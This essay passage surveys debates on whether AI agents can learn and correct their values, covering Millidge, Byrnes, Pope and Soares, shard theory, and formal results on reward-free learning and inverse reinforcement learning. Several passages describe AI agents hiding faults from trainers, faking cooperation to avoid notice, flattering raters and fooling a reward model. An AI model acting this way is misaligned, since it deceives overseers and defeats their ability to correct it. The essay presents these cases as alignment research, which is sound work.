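The critic replied that a complete reversal is unrepresentative, and that learning may cope well with smaller changes. This seems right about chess, since the program would play in much the same way if it received 0.9 for a win instead of 1. The example shows that what an agent comes to want depends on its reward, but not how exact the reward has to be. Byrnes used it to make a point about people, who he thinks have fairly simple innate rewards but complex adult preferences. The critic drew the opposite lesson from that simplicity, arguing that if a simple reward can produce human values, perhaps many other simple rewards could too. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a stronger claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities.

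### Training can punish bad values too

Some critics say that a model can fail because of its values just as easily as because of its beliefs. If half of the training examples are about good conduct, a model with bad values will make errors on that half, and gradient descent will correct them. Training can also refine the rules a model has already learned. A model that has learned never to lie might reveal a friend's hiding place to someone who wants to kill that friend. Its trainers would penalize this, and the model would learn a subtler rule.

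This is a good answer to the claim that training cannot teach values at all, but the argument is about an agent left to itself. Here the correction comes from people who chose the examples and decided which answers were good, and it would stop if they did. Errors about logarithms would continue to cause trouble for the model even without supervision.

An agent can also game people's ratings, an objection Byrnes raised to Silver and Sutton's scheme. It may get a higher score for kindness by flattering the rater, but flattery won't change a mathematical fact such as the logarithm of 5,000.

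### An agent that wants to have the right values

An agent might already want to have the values its trainers intended. If it then noticed that it liked making users dependent, it would have its own reason to change. People sometimes want to have different desires, as when a smoker wishes he did not want cigarettes.

For an agent of this kind, mistakes about values are mistakes about facts, because what its trainers wanted is a factual question. The agent can look for evidence by asking them, reading what they wrote or watching how they react. Some writers think that this tends to make the agent more aligned. An agent that cares mainly about people and only slightly about itself may see its self-interest as a flaw and help them remove it, while one that cares mainly about itself won't want to. On this view, developers only have to get an agent's aims close enough to right that it will help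 correct the remaining errors.

Bushnaq accepts that an agent might have such a desire, but he answers that somebody first has to put it there, and that it must be strong and accurate enough to override the agent's other desires when they conflict with it. An agent might instead learn to want its trainers' approval, which would look the same in most of training but would give it a reason to hide its faults. So the reply presupposes one correct value, and the argument still applies to that value. The reply does make the problem smaller, since a single well-chosen aim might allow an agent to correct many others. Nobody has shown how accurate that first aim would have to be.

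### Other people push back

Bad values do sometimes seem to cause trouble for the agent who has them. A person who cheats his friends loses them, and developers can retrain or shut down a system that behaves badly.

Bad values cause trouble for an agent if other people notice its bad conduct, have some power over it and control something it wants. All three conditions hold for many AI systems in ordinary use. But the reaction teaches the agent about other people, namely that they object when they see it do certain things. It can respond by changing its aim or by taking more care not to be seen. Byrnes says that psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths to care about others ended up teaching them to fake empathy better. He also thinks it is a mistake to expect that an agent rewarded for cooperating in the 95% of situations where cooperation benefits it will keep cooperating in the other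 5%.

That prediction is less certain than Byrnes makes it sound. He accepts that an agent's learned value function can differ from its reward in situations it has not met before. An agent that had cooperated thousands of times might therefore keep cooperating in an unfamiliar case where betrayal would bring more reward. If it tried betrayal and received that reward, the habit would weaken. So pushback might teach an agent a real preference for cooperation, but that preference may not last once the pushback stops.

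Objections from other people are also external feedback. An agent that improves because people complain is learning from their judgement, as defenders of the argument say it must.

### Pain, pleasure and moral facts

Some experiences may themselves be evidence about what is good, which would be a deeper challenge to the claim that mistaken values cause no noticeable failure. For instance, a toddler who touches a hot stove seems to learn from her pain that burns are bad.

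If her pain is only a built-in reward, it doesn't threaten the argument. But one could make the stronger claim that agony really is bad and that anyone who feels it can tell. If so, an agent can learn from experience at least one thing about desirability that doesn't depend on what it already wanted. This would only help an agent that has feelings, and AlphaZero may feel nothing when it gets −1 for a loss. The agent would also have to move from "my pain is bad for me" to caring about everyone else's pain. Knowing that pain is bad for whoever feels it isn't enough, since a torturer knows this and uses it against his victim.

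Moral realists believe that there are facts about what is good which don't depend on what anyone wants. Some of them also think that nobody could fully understand these facts without being motivated by them. If they are right, an agent that learned enough would correct its aims, and the argument would fail. But they have to explain how learning a fact could create a new motive in an agent that had no related wish. Other realists accept that someone could fully understand a moral fact and not care. On their view, a machine that makes paperclips could learn and accept the true moral theory without changing its aim.

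Some people who reject moral realism believe that what you should do depends on what you would care about if you understood everything. On this view, an agent can be wrong about its own values and find out by thinking harder. But if the paperclip machine would still want paperclips once it understood everything, it has made no mistake, however bad the result is for everyone else. The argument is therefore compatible with several views about morality. It assumes that knowledge alone does not create motivation, and realists who think moral understanding always motivates deny this.

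### Changing aims by argument

An agent might also doubt its values without meeting any failure in the world. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped some of our values for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct, so we should trust those values less. The philosophers Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that these arguments support drastic changes to human values and that writers on AI alignment had not discussed them. An AI system could apply similar reasoning to itself, since it may know that its aims came from a flawed training process.

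This makes it doubtful that an agent's aims would always stay the same. But an agent will only change its aims for this reason if it already cares whether they have a respectable origin, and its developers might not like the change. Reasoning that leads an agent to give up a wish to make people dependent on it could, by similar steps, lead it to give up a wish to be kind to them. Dale and Saad suggest that a system that becomes unaligned in response to a debunking argument is probably vulnerable to other alignment failures too.

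An uncorrected aim need not be dangerous, either. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that if a mix of strange drives produces today's mostly good behaviour, a similar mix might produce equally good behaviour in more powerful systems. It compares this with image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though they can be fooled by small changes to a picture that would not fool a person. How reassuring this is depends on the stakes and on how far the new situations differ from the old ones. A robot that likes tidy floors for odd reasons may be safe in the first tenant's flat, where a coin in an open dish harms nobody.

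## The view that value judgements are easy to learn and extend far

Most people don't know how to engineer a virus that would cause a devastating plague, but they know they don't want anyone to do it. Steven Byrnes uses this example in his review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), to explain a view that he doubts. On this view, people can have preferences about things that nobody knows how to do yet, so an AI system that learned those preferences could apply them to plans well beyond its current abilities.

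Beren Millidge argued for this view in a 2024 essay, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, whose title reverses a claim by Yudkowsky and Soares. He started from an offhand remark in a paper on training language models, in which the researchers guessed that a reward model usually generalises better than the model whose answers it scores. Millidge mostly uses "alignment" to mean the ability to judge outcomes and "capabilities" to mean the ability to bring them about. Yudkowsky and Soares were talking about what a system wants, so Millidge could be right about judgement without refuting them.

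### Small judges and cautious judges

Millidge points out that reward models are often small and easy to train. A common design takes a language model and adds one layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. If that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆, the score could be a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The layer has 4,096 weights to train, while the language model underneath may have billions. Millidge takes this as evidence that judging well requires much less learning than acting well.

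The layer can be this small because the model underneath already represents features such as whether an answer is rude or dangerous. This supports Millidge's claim, at least for a model that already represents a lot about the world. But reversing the sign of every weight, like reversing AlphaZero's reward, gives a layer that is just as easy to train and scores the worst answers highest. Training produces the original layer rather than the reversed one because people compared answers and labelled which were better. So the small size shows that such a model needs little external feedback to pick out a standard, but it doesn't show that the model needs none.

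Millidge also thinks that uncertainty is easier for a judge to handle than for an agent. A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, and this will usually be fine. An agent trying to achieve something in an unpredictable world has to take some risks and choose the right ones.

Suppose the household robot finds a small silver disc on the floor, a kind of object it has never seen. It assumes that touching the disc would be bad and leaves it there. The disc is a button battery, and the child may swallow it. Caution kept the robot from acting rashly, but leaving the battery there could also do harm. To choose well, the robot would have to know what batteries do to children and count that as bad. Millidge accepts that caution is often not the best policy for an agent that needs to explore, though he thinks it makes sense for the values of a very powerful AI.

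A cautious judge also has to detect when it is unsure, so mathematical versions of this rule need some measure of uncertainty. In the coin example, the robot had no reason to be unsure.

### Checking an answer against a standard

Millidge's most general argument is that judging is easier than producing. Mathematicians can usually check a proof much faster than they could have found it. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error by hand, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Millidge thinks we can also easily tell whether an imagined situation would be good, while finding a way to create it is much harder.

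But anyone who checks the multiplication already knows that the answer should be 8,633. The robot can likewise check that the coin is in its dish, and just as easily that the dish is within the child's reach, but it can't learn from either check which fact matters more. Millidge's comparison shows that applying a standard is often easier than meeting it, but it doesn't explain how a judge acquires the standard.

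Judging can be hard even when everyone agrees on the standard. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but proving that a move is the best can be as hard as finding it. In Silver and Sutton's argument, the expert who wrongly rejected the unusual exercise plan knew what fitness was but misjudged what the plan would do. Millidge could reply that the expert would have recognised the good outcome if someone had described it. This is a fair defence of his claim about outcomes, but an agent has to choose between plans, and it often cannot foresee their outcomes.

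Pope, an AI researcher whose case for optimism is similar to Millidge's, thinks this gap could help a system teach itself. Byrnes quotes him as saying that if a system can judge its outputs better than it can produce them, it can generate many, score them and train on the best. This training could bring its outputs up to its own standard, but it wouldn't show whether the standard was right.

Byrnes adds that judgement can improve without a perfect external check. Mathematicians developed a good sense of which ideas are plausible long before computers could verify proofs, and an agent might refine its values by reflection in a similar way. But mathematicians can catch errors by finding that two of their ideas contradict each other. An agent can't catch bad values this way if they are consistent, as they would be in a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

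### What people and children get right

According to Millidge, nearly all human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't get it, and very few arise because people mistake a bad situation for a good one.

However, one of his two main causes, not knowing what you want, is itself a failure of value judgement. For AI, he treats deciding what the system should aim for as part of the developers' job, so his argument covers only the mistakes that remain after someone has settled the aim.

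It is also unclear what would count as a mistake. In an online exchange about whether people "generalise correctly", one participant objected that we infer human values from how people behave, so most people's behaviour will fit those values whatever they are. To find out whether people misjudge outcomes, we would need a standard for which outcomes they ought to prefer that isn't based on their behaviour, and people disagree about what it should be. For example, one commenter on Byrnes's review saw factory farming as a sign that much ordinary morality depends on social pressure. Another replied that most people don't think factory farming is seriously wrong.

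Millidge's remaining argument is that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. This is evidence that preferences can develop earlier than skills, but it doesn't show that those preferences are good ones. A toddler who has never seen a coin may immediately want to put it in her mouth, which could kill her.

Children also get a lot of help learning what to want. *Value Internalization* (2024) proposes that many of the rewards in a child's environment come from other people, through praise, smiles, punishment and correction. If so, early value learning is partly learning from external feedback.

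### Values learned from human writing

Unlike a toddler, a language model starts with a vast amount of human writing. Millidge argues that people love to discuss values, so a model that learns to predict their writing comes to understand those values with little extra training. This is probably his strongest point, and it helps with the coin example.

Parents and doctors have often written about choking, so a robot with a language model could recognise the danger on its first day in the new home, without waiting for an accident.

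A model that learns from text receives a great deal of external supervision, because the text contains many human judgements, such as "keep coins away from toddlers". Most of the people who wrote them weren't trying to train a model. Researchers call this kind of learning "unsupervised" because nobody marks each example as right or wrong.

Removing the supervision would be difficult. Even if developers deleted every sentence that called something good, bad, safe or dangerous, the model would still read about parents who rushed to help their choking child. It would learn from such behaviour what people try to prevent, which is also evidence about their values.

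A model that learns values from text also learns the mistakes of the people who wrote it. If all the text came from a society that accepted slavery, the model would learn the usual arguments for slavery. It might also learn some objections, if anyone had written them down, but developers or users would still have to decide which judgements it should follow. Millidge acknowledges that choosing whose values to give an AI is a large unsolved problem.

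### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Pope and Nora Belrose went further in their essay "AI is easy to control", arguing that it would be easy to instil human values in an AI. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Soares objected that people often confuse the claim that an AI will be able to work out what people want with the claim that it will care. He thinks the first is obviously true and says that nobody disputed it. He doesn't expect an AI to care by default, and considers getting it to care the hard part.

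Pope replied in the comments that he and Belrose meant that human values are easy for a network to learn and also easy to connect to its decisions. They concluded that networks, as they became more capable, would become aligned before any of them could destroy civilisation.

Suppose two household robots use the same language model. Both answer yes when asked whether a coin in an open dish is dangerous to a toddler. The first robot gets a reward of 1 for every object it stores, so its answer doesn't affect what it does. The second robot gets the reward only if the language model judges the result to be safe, so it learns to put the coin somewhere else.

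This example supports both sides. Soares is right that knowing is not enough, since the robots know the same things and act differently. Pope can point out that the designers needed only a small change to connect knowledge with action. But the second robot's reward now comes from a language model, which the robot might learn to fool, perhaps by covering the dish with a cloth to hide the coin. Millidge accepts that a reward model can have such weaknesses, and that an agent may find them if it optimises directly against the model without restraint.

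Pretraining may supply some of the connection in language models, as Byrnes allows, but the connection can be weak. According to *alignment is proven tractable*, developers can now make progress on giving language models values, but the results are brittle. Users can get around a model's values with deliberate tricks, and the model sometimes fails even when no one is trying to trick it. The essay treats such models as the easiest case because they lack effective long-term memory and have to stay aligned only until their context resets.

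Soares doubts that copying human thought would also copy human motives. He imagines an AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann in a great many situations. It might use von Neumann's style of reasoning to work out that it isn't human, then ask what it really wants before helping anyone. The same reasoning could lead to a different conclusion in a mind with different motives. But the example doesn't show that the AI's motives would differ from von Neumann's, because training on so many of his thoughts might reproduce much of what he cared about.

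### Simple rewards and rich experience

Pope and Alex Turner offer another reason for optimism, which doesn't depend on text. They think people develop complicated values from fairly simple inborn rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre CHAI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives an example. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and your brain's reward system responds. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with your friend. After many such events, you generally value friendship, and this influences your choices when friends are involved. Pope and Turner call such an influence a *shard*, and they think human values consist of many shards.

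They argue that the inborn rewards must be crude. Researchers find it hard to locate the part of a trained neural network that represents trees. A person's concept of death would be similarly hard for genes to target, because each brain has to learn it and may store it in a different place. So genes probably can't attach fear directly to that concept, and the fear has to grow out of something simpler. A critic answered that evolution doesn't need to locate the concept, because a genetic variant that happens to make people fear death can spread if that fear helps them survive.

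If shard theory is right, developers might not need to write down every human value. They could try to give an AI suitable rewards and experiences, and let it develop values much as humans do. In a discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, one defender of the theory says that it suggests "a relatively simple procedure" for recreating the important part of this process. Another participant fears that similar conditions could produce many different sets of values. Each might work about equally well for those who held it, but a world that fully satisfied one set could be terrible by the standards of another.

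Even if the inborn rewards are simple, it matters which ones they are. If the brain's reward system responded to a friend's tears instead of her smile, the same learning process could make someone cruel. Byrnes also doubts that the relevant rewards are simple in the way the theory needs. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that human social and moral drives respond to more than outward behaviour, and that the brain's reward system can also roughly detect what is going on in the rest of the brain. An AI rewarded whenever someone smiled would lack this mechanism and might learn only to produce smiles.

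Pope and Belrose also used how people acquire values as evidence that AI will be easy to align. Byrnes questioned the comparison in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), and added that nearly all of their essay's arguments would fail if developers trained future AI differently. An agent that learned mainly from its own rewards, rather than from human writing as a language model does, would depend much more on getting those rewards right.

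### New concepts and new options

In his 2025 review, Byrnes grants that an AI with a robust motive to be helpful could act on it in a wide range of situations. He questions whether training will produce a motive robust enough to survive the changes the AI itself causes. People make progress by coming up with ideas, keeping the ones that hold up and building on them. An AI that could do this without human help would keep finding options and ways of thinking that nobody considered during its training. In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models did not yet do this to a significant degree.

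To show what might happen, he imagines a designer called Ev who created humans 100,000 years ago. She gave them a drive to seek novelty and beauty so that they would explore their surroundings. When she returns today, she finds people indoors, exploring the imaginary landscapes of video games. They still have the drive, but they have invented a new way to satisfy it.

New concepts can cause a deeper problem. Suppose Ev wanted people to pass on their genes, and a future technology lets them replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that protects them from cancer. She might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about inheritance in general or DNA itself. Nothing that happened 100,000 years ago would have made her choose between the two. Similarly, an AI that aims to keep people alive could have to decide whether copying a dying patient's brain onto a computer counts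 as keeping the patient alive.

The plague example avoids this difficulty. Even if the method of making the virus is completely new, the result is familiar, because huge numbers of people die. Millidge's view is most convincing when an agent finds a new route to an outcome that people have already judged, and less convincing when people would have to extend their own concepts before they could judge the outcome.

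One commenter on the review replied that human drives are a poor guide because they depend on simple sensations. For example, an artificial sweetener can satisfy a craving for sugar without providing any food. But someone who cares about nutrition can judge a new product by asking what it does to the body. General concepts carry over to new cases better than sensations do, and developers can use language to give an AI aims based on such concepts. Another commenter pointed out that developers give models a far more detailed specification than Ev gave humans, including vast amounts of human writing and sometimes explicit rules of conduct.

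This reply answers the video game example well. It would also help the robot, since the aim of keeping the child safe covers coins, batteries and even toys not yet invented. But the robot might keep her in her cot all day, because fewer accidents happen there. Its designers could rule this out by giving it the broader aim of a good childhood, but that would be harder to define. They would also need to check what the robot had learned to aim for. If it aimed for whatever her parents call safe, it would behave just like a robot that aimed for her safety until her parents overlooked a danger.

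Byrnes thinks that building an AI around a learned concept might work, but he wants a plan that would hold through endless rounds of new ideas without anyone correcting the AI's course, and he knows of no precedent for one. Pope is more hopeful. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* quotes him as saying that he expects alignment methods mostly to keep working as AI becomes more capable, and that researchers can study the risks by experimenting on current systems. They could, for instance, let a system keep learning in several test environments and see how its behaviour changes. Byrnes supports testing before release but doubts that it could give much confidence, since he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

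An AI could also ask people what to do when a new idea leaves its aims unclear. Byrnes agrees that this would help if people took part in almost every step, but he expects developers to build systems that work without them. An AI that asks whether the copied brain counts as the patient is also asking for external feedback, because its learned values do not settle the question.

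## Whether an agent's own experience can show what is desirable

Suppose nobody can answer the household robot's questions, and its designers have unplugged the camera that counted stored objects. The robot still sees the rooms, acts, and sees what happens next, and it can keep a perfect record of this for years. Under certain strict conditions, the robot provably can never learn from this record what to aim for. Real agents often fail to meet these conditions, so it matters which condition fails and what the agent can learn as a result.

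### Two rules that agree in the first flat

One way to score a state is the *owner rule*, which gives 1 if things are where the owner wants them and 0 otherwise. Another is the *floor rule*, which gives 1 if the floor is empty and 0 otherwise. The first tenant wanted nothing left on her floor, and the robot only put objects away in their proper places. The two rules therefore gave the same score to every state the robot saw in her flat, but their scores differ once a child starts building with blocks.

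| Situation | Owner rule | Floor rule |
|---|---|---|
| First flat: jacket and shoes on the floor | 0 | 0 |
| First flat: jacket put away, shoes on the floor | 0 | 0 |
| First flat: jacket and shoes put away | 1 | 1 |
| New home: child building a tower on the floor, everything else put away | 1 | 0 |
| New home: robot has put the blocks in their box while the child was still building | 0 | 1 |

The robot could not have told these two rules apart even if someone had given it the correct score for every state in the first flat, because both rules predict the same scores there. Those scores would have ruled out many other rules, such as one that rewards a messy floor. In the new home, the robot could tell the two apart from a parent's answer to one question about the tower.

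### Why the record leaves the odds unchanged

Let D be the robot's record of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Let R be a candidate for the correct reward function, and P(R) the probability that the robot gives this candidate at the start. Bayes' rule determines the probability it should give R after seeing the record:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / Σ P(D | R′) P(R′)

The sum runs over all the candidates. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If hₜ is everything in the record up to and including state sₜ, then:

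P(D | R) = P(s₀ | R) × the product over all steps t of [ P(aₜ | hₜ, R) × P(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, R) ]

Now assume three things:

- **No scores.** The record contains states and actions, but no rewards or ratings.
- **Uninformed choices.** Whoever chose the actions did not use the correct reward function, so P(aₜ | hₜ, R) = P(aₜ | hₜ).
- **An uninformative world.** The starting state and the results of actions are equally likely whichever candidate is correct, so P(s₀ | R) = P(s₀) and P(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, R) = P(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

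R then drops out of every factor, and P(D | R) is the same number, P(D), for every candidate. The candidates' starting probabilities add up to 1, so the sum in Bayes' rule is also P(D), and it cancels:

P(R | D) = P(D) P(R) / P(D) = P(R)

For example, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 for the owner rule and 0.3 for the floor rule. It has a 0.4 chance of trying to put the jacket away, and an attempt has a 0.9 chance of success, whichever rule is correct. A successful attempt therefore has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 under both rules. After a success, the new probability of the owner rule is (0.36 × 0.7) / (0.36 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.3) = 0.7, the same as before, and more steps would not change it.

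Seeing the tower doesn't help either. The robot can work out that the rules give different answers about it, but under these assumptions it was equally likely to see a tower whichever rule was correct.

The robot can still correct its beliefs about things like whether a shelf is level, which would help it follow either rule. It also keeps whatever knowledge it began with. If its designers had given the owner rule a starting probability of 0.99, the robot would probably treat the tower well, but that knowledge would have come from the designers.

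The three views of value learning differ partly in which assumption they drop. Silver and Sutton's agents receive measurements and reports from users, so their records contain scores. Millidge's language models learn from text by people who had some idea of what they valued, so the choices it records were informed.

The assumption of an uninformative world is also false in ordinary homes. A shoe rack by the door is more likely in a home whose owner wants shoes kept there, and a child is more likely to cry if clearing her tower was a mistake. The robot could learn from both, but only if it already assumed that people arrange their homes roughly as they like them and that crying is a bad sign. It could not get either assumption from a record of states and actions alone.

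### Treating one's own choices as evidence

An agent might try to solve this problem by treating its own behaviour as evidence. Suppose the robot gives each rule a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random when it meets the tower. It picks the floor rule and clears the blocks away. Later it finds this action in its record and assumes that an agent who knew the correct rule had chosen it. It expects such an agent to clear the tower with a probability of 0.9 if the floor rule is correct and 0.1 if the owner rule is. It therefore raises the floor rule's probability from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. After it clears a second tower, the same reasoning raises the probability to about 0.99.

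The robot picked its rule at random and then mistook that choice for evidence, so it would have become just as confident in the other rule if it had picked that one.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies this mistake in models that learn by predicting an expert's actions. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens each box with probability one half. But in its training data, the prize was always in the box the expert opened. If the model opens box 1 and treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it will be certain of finding the prize there, when the chance is still one half.

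To avoid the mistake, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, something it did to the world without knowing the hidden fact. In the notation of causal inference, this is do(a):

- treating the action as the expert's: P(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = 1
- treating it as an intervention: P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

The second figure equals the starting probability, for the same reason that the robot's record left its odds unchanged. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the mistake because it takes the agent's action as given and learns only from what followed.

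They also tried both kinds of update in a game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert whom the model imitates pulls the best lever with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. When the model treated its own pulls as the expert's, it settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs of twenty pulls. In one of these it pulled lever 3 nineteen times, though most pulls paid nothing. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it moved towards the best lever in all three runs.

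Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. This result is three times as likely if another lever is best (0.75 against 0.25), so the odds that lever 3 is best should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1). A model that treats its own pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it, therefore multiplies the odds by 6 × ⅓ = 2 and becomes more confident in lever 3 each time it fails.

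The error disappears if the model's observations include or reveal the hidden fact. An expert who knows the fact can also train the model by showing what the expert would do in each situation the model gets into. Training only on recordings of the expert is generally not enough. In the lever game, the model could recover because the payouts depended on which lever was best. Without payouts, even a model that updated correctly would have learned nothing about which lever to prefer.

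### What an agent can learn without rewards

An agent without rewards can still learn what its actions lead to. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved how much experience is enough for such an agent to pursue any aim that someone gives it later.

In this setting, the agent first explores for a number of episodes, each lasting H steps, and sees only states. After exploration ends, it receives a reward function, which may have been chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must find a nearly optimal policy for it using only the record of its exploration.

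To explore thoroughly, the agent sets itself a temporary reward of 1 for reaching a particular state at a particular step, and learns a policy for getting there. It does this for every state and step. It then collects data by following a random mixture of these policies, estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, and uses these estimates to plan for whatever reward it receives.

With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and an allowed shortfall of ε, the number of episodes grows roughly as H⁵S²A/ε². Jin and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. With a single reward known in advance, the figure is about H²SA/ε². Preparing for every possible aim therefore takes at least about S times as many episodes, or 1,000 times as many in a world with 1,000 states. Preparing for a short list of aims takes fewer. *Nearly Minimax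 Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method for N candidate rewards in which the number of episodes grows with the logarithm of N and has no extra factor of S.

After exploring the new home in this way, the robot could follow the owner rule or the floor rule equally well. It would know how to empty the floor and how to leave the tower standing, but it would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

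This kind of exploration also gives the agent no reason to avoid harm. The method seeks out every state the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching, which could include the one where the child has put the coin in her mouth. It also ignores states that no policy is likely to reach. Ignoring them is safe under Jin and colleagues' assumption that each reward lies between 0 and 1, because a very rare state then makes little difference to the total, but it would not be safe if one rare accident could outweigh everything else. The proof also requires a finite list of states and actions, and dynamics that stay the same when the agent starts to plan.

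In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski argues that learning to predict is easier to get started than learning to act, because a learner whose prediction fails sees what happened instead and can move its prediction towards that. After a bad action, the learner doesn't see what the alternatives would have brought, and it may not know which of its earlier actions to blame. For example, a company that earns $100,000 in a quarter can't tell from that alone whether to reward its chief executive.

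The usual solution is to learn a model of payoffs, such as the critic in reinforcement learning, and use it to judge actions. If the expected payoff rises after an action, the action was probably good. Demski suspects that learning to act always requires such a model, but he discusses possible exceptions. Policy-gradient methods can credit a reward to every action that came before it and rely on the errors to cancel out, though he thinks this requires the agent to return to similar situations many times. Evolution needs no model because reproductive success determines which genes spread, but an animal can't use that signal to learn during its own life.

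All of these methods assume that there is a payoff to explain, and with the camera unplugged the robot has none.

### Working backwards from someone else's behaviour

The robot could instead watch someone who knows what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. If a\* is the action that the person takes in state s, then for every other action a:

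Σ P(s′ | s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of the next state under the person's policy, and the sums run over all possible next states. So the person's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

Many reward functions satisfy this condition. A reward of 0 everywhere always does, because both sides are then 0. Ng and Russell therefore chose among these functions using preferences of their own, which do not come from the data. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, one of these is a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and Ng and Russell noted that other choices might work too.

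*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. Some of the differences between these functions are harmless. For example, the robot's original reward is 0 for picking up a jacket and 1 for putting it in the wardrobe, with γ = 0.9. Another reward function might give 0.45 for picking it up, 0.5 for putting it away, and −0.5 for dropping it again. The return for the whole job is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 under the alternative. Both make the same behaviour optimal, so it doesn't matter which one the robot learns.

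Other differences matter as soon as the situation changes. A person who behaves optimally reveals her choices only in the states she visits. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in other states could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there more attractive than what she did. If the robot had learned its aim by watching the first tenant, her behaviour would have fitted both the owner rule and the floor rule, because she never had a child's tower on her floor.

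A change in the dynamics can cause the same problem even in familiar states. Suppose that when the robot puts a ball in a box in the first flat, the ball stays there 80% of the time and rolls out 20% of the time. In the new home, the box stands on a slope, so the ball stays only 20% of the time and rolls out 80% of the time.

| | Ball stays | Ball rolls out | Average in first flat | Average in new home |
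|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rival reward | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

In the first flat, both rewards give the same average for putting the ball in the box, so they produce the same behaviour there. In the new home, the rival makes using the box seem very attractive, even though putting the ball there usually fails. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose results change, and any average reward one chooses, some rival fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average under the new dynamics. So no amount of watching in the first flat could guarantee that the robot had learned a reward that works in the new home.

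This proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action. If they depend only on the state and the action, this kind of rival is no longer possible. Watching the same person in several environments also helps, because fewer rewards fit their behavior in all of them. Combining two kinds of data can rule out more than either alone if each excludes possibilities that the other leaves open, though Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar possibilities open within a single environment.

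These results assume that the observer knows how the person's behaviour depends on her reward, for example that she always acts optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, relax this assumption by studying people who are still learning what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of films. They first assume only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then predict her best choice well by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But the observer can't learn how much she likes each option, because someone who ends up always watching thrillers might prefer them slightly or enormously.

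An observer can learn more about an agent's rewards if the agent keeps making mistakes in a known pattern. Suppose the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If the agent eventually chooses thrillers three times as often as comedies, the reward for thrillers is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate rewards this way if the agent's own estimates converge and the total of the rewards is fixed. The method depends on knowing how the agent's mistakes arise, which an observer can't always learn by watching.

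### Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

In the new home, the parents leave the tower on the floor all evening. Perhaps they want their child to finish it, or perhaps they want the floor clear but are too tired to tidy up. The robot has to guess both what they want and how well their behaviour achieves it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a combination of a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Even then, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour if the planner can be anything at all. The first tenant's tidying, for example, has at least four explanations:

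- She wants a tidy flat and is fairly good at getting what she wants.
- She wants an untidy flat and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- She wants nothing in particular and tidies regardless.
- She wants to make exactly the movements she makes, each for its own sake.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The explanation in which she wants an untidy flat is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign to the planner and the reward. The last two explanations are among the simplest possible, since they need little more than a description of what she does. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and that takes a lot of information because human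 biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

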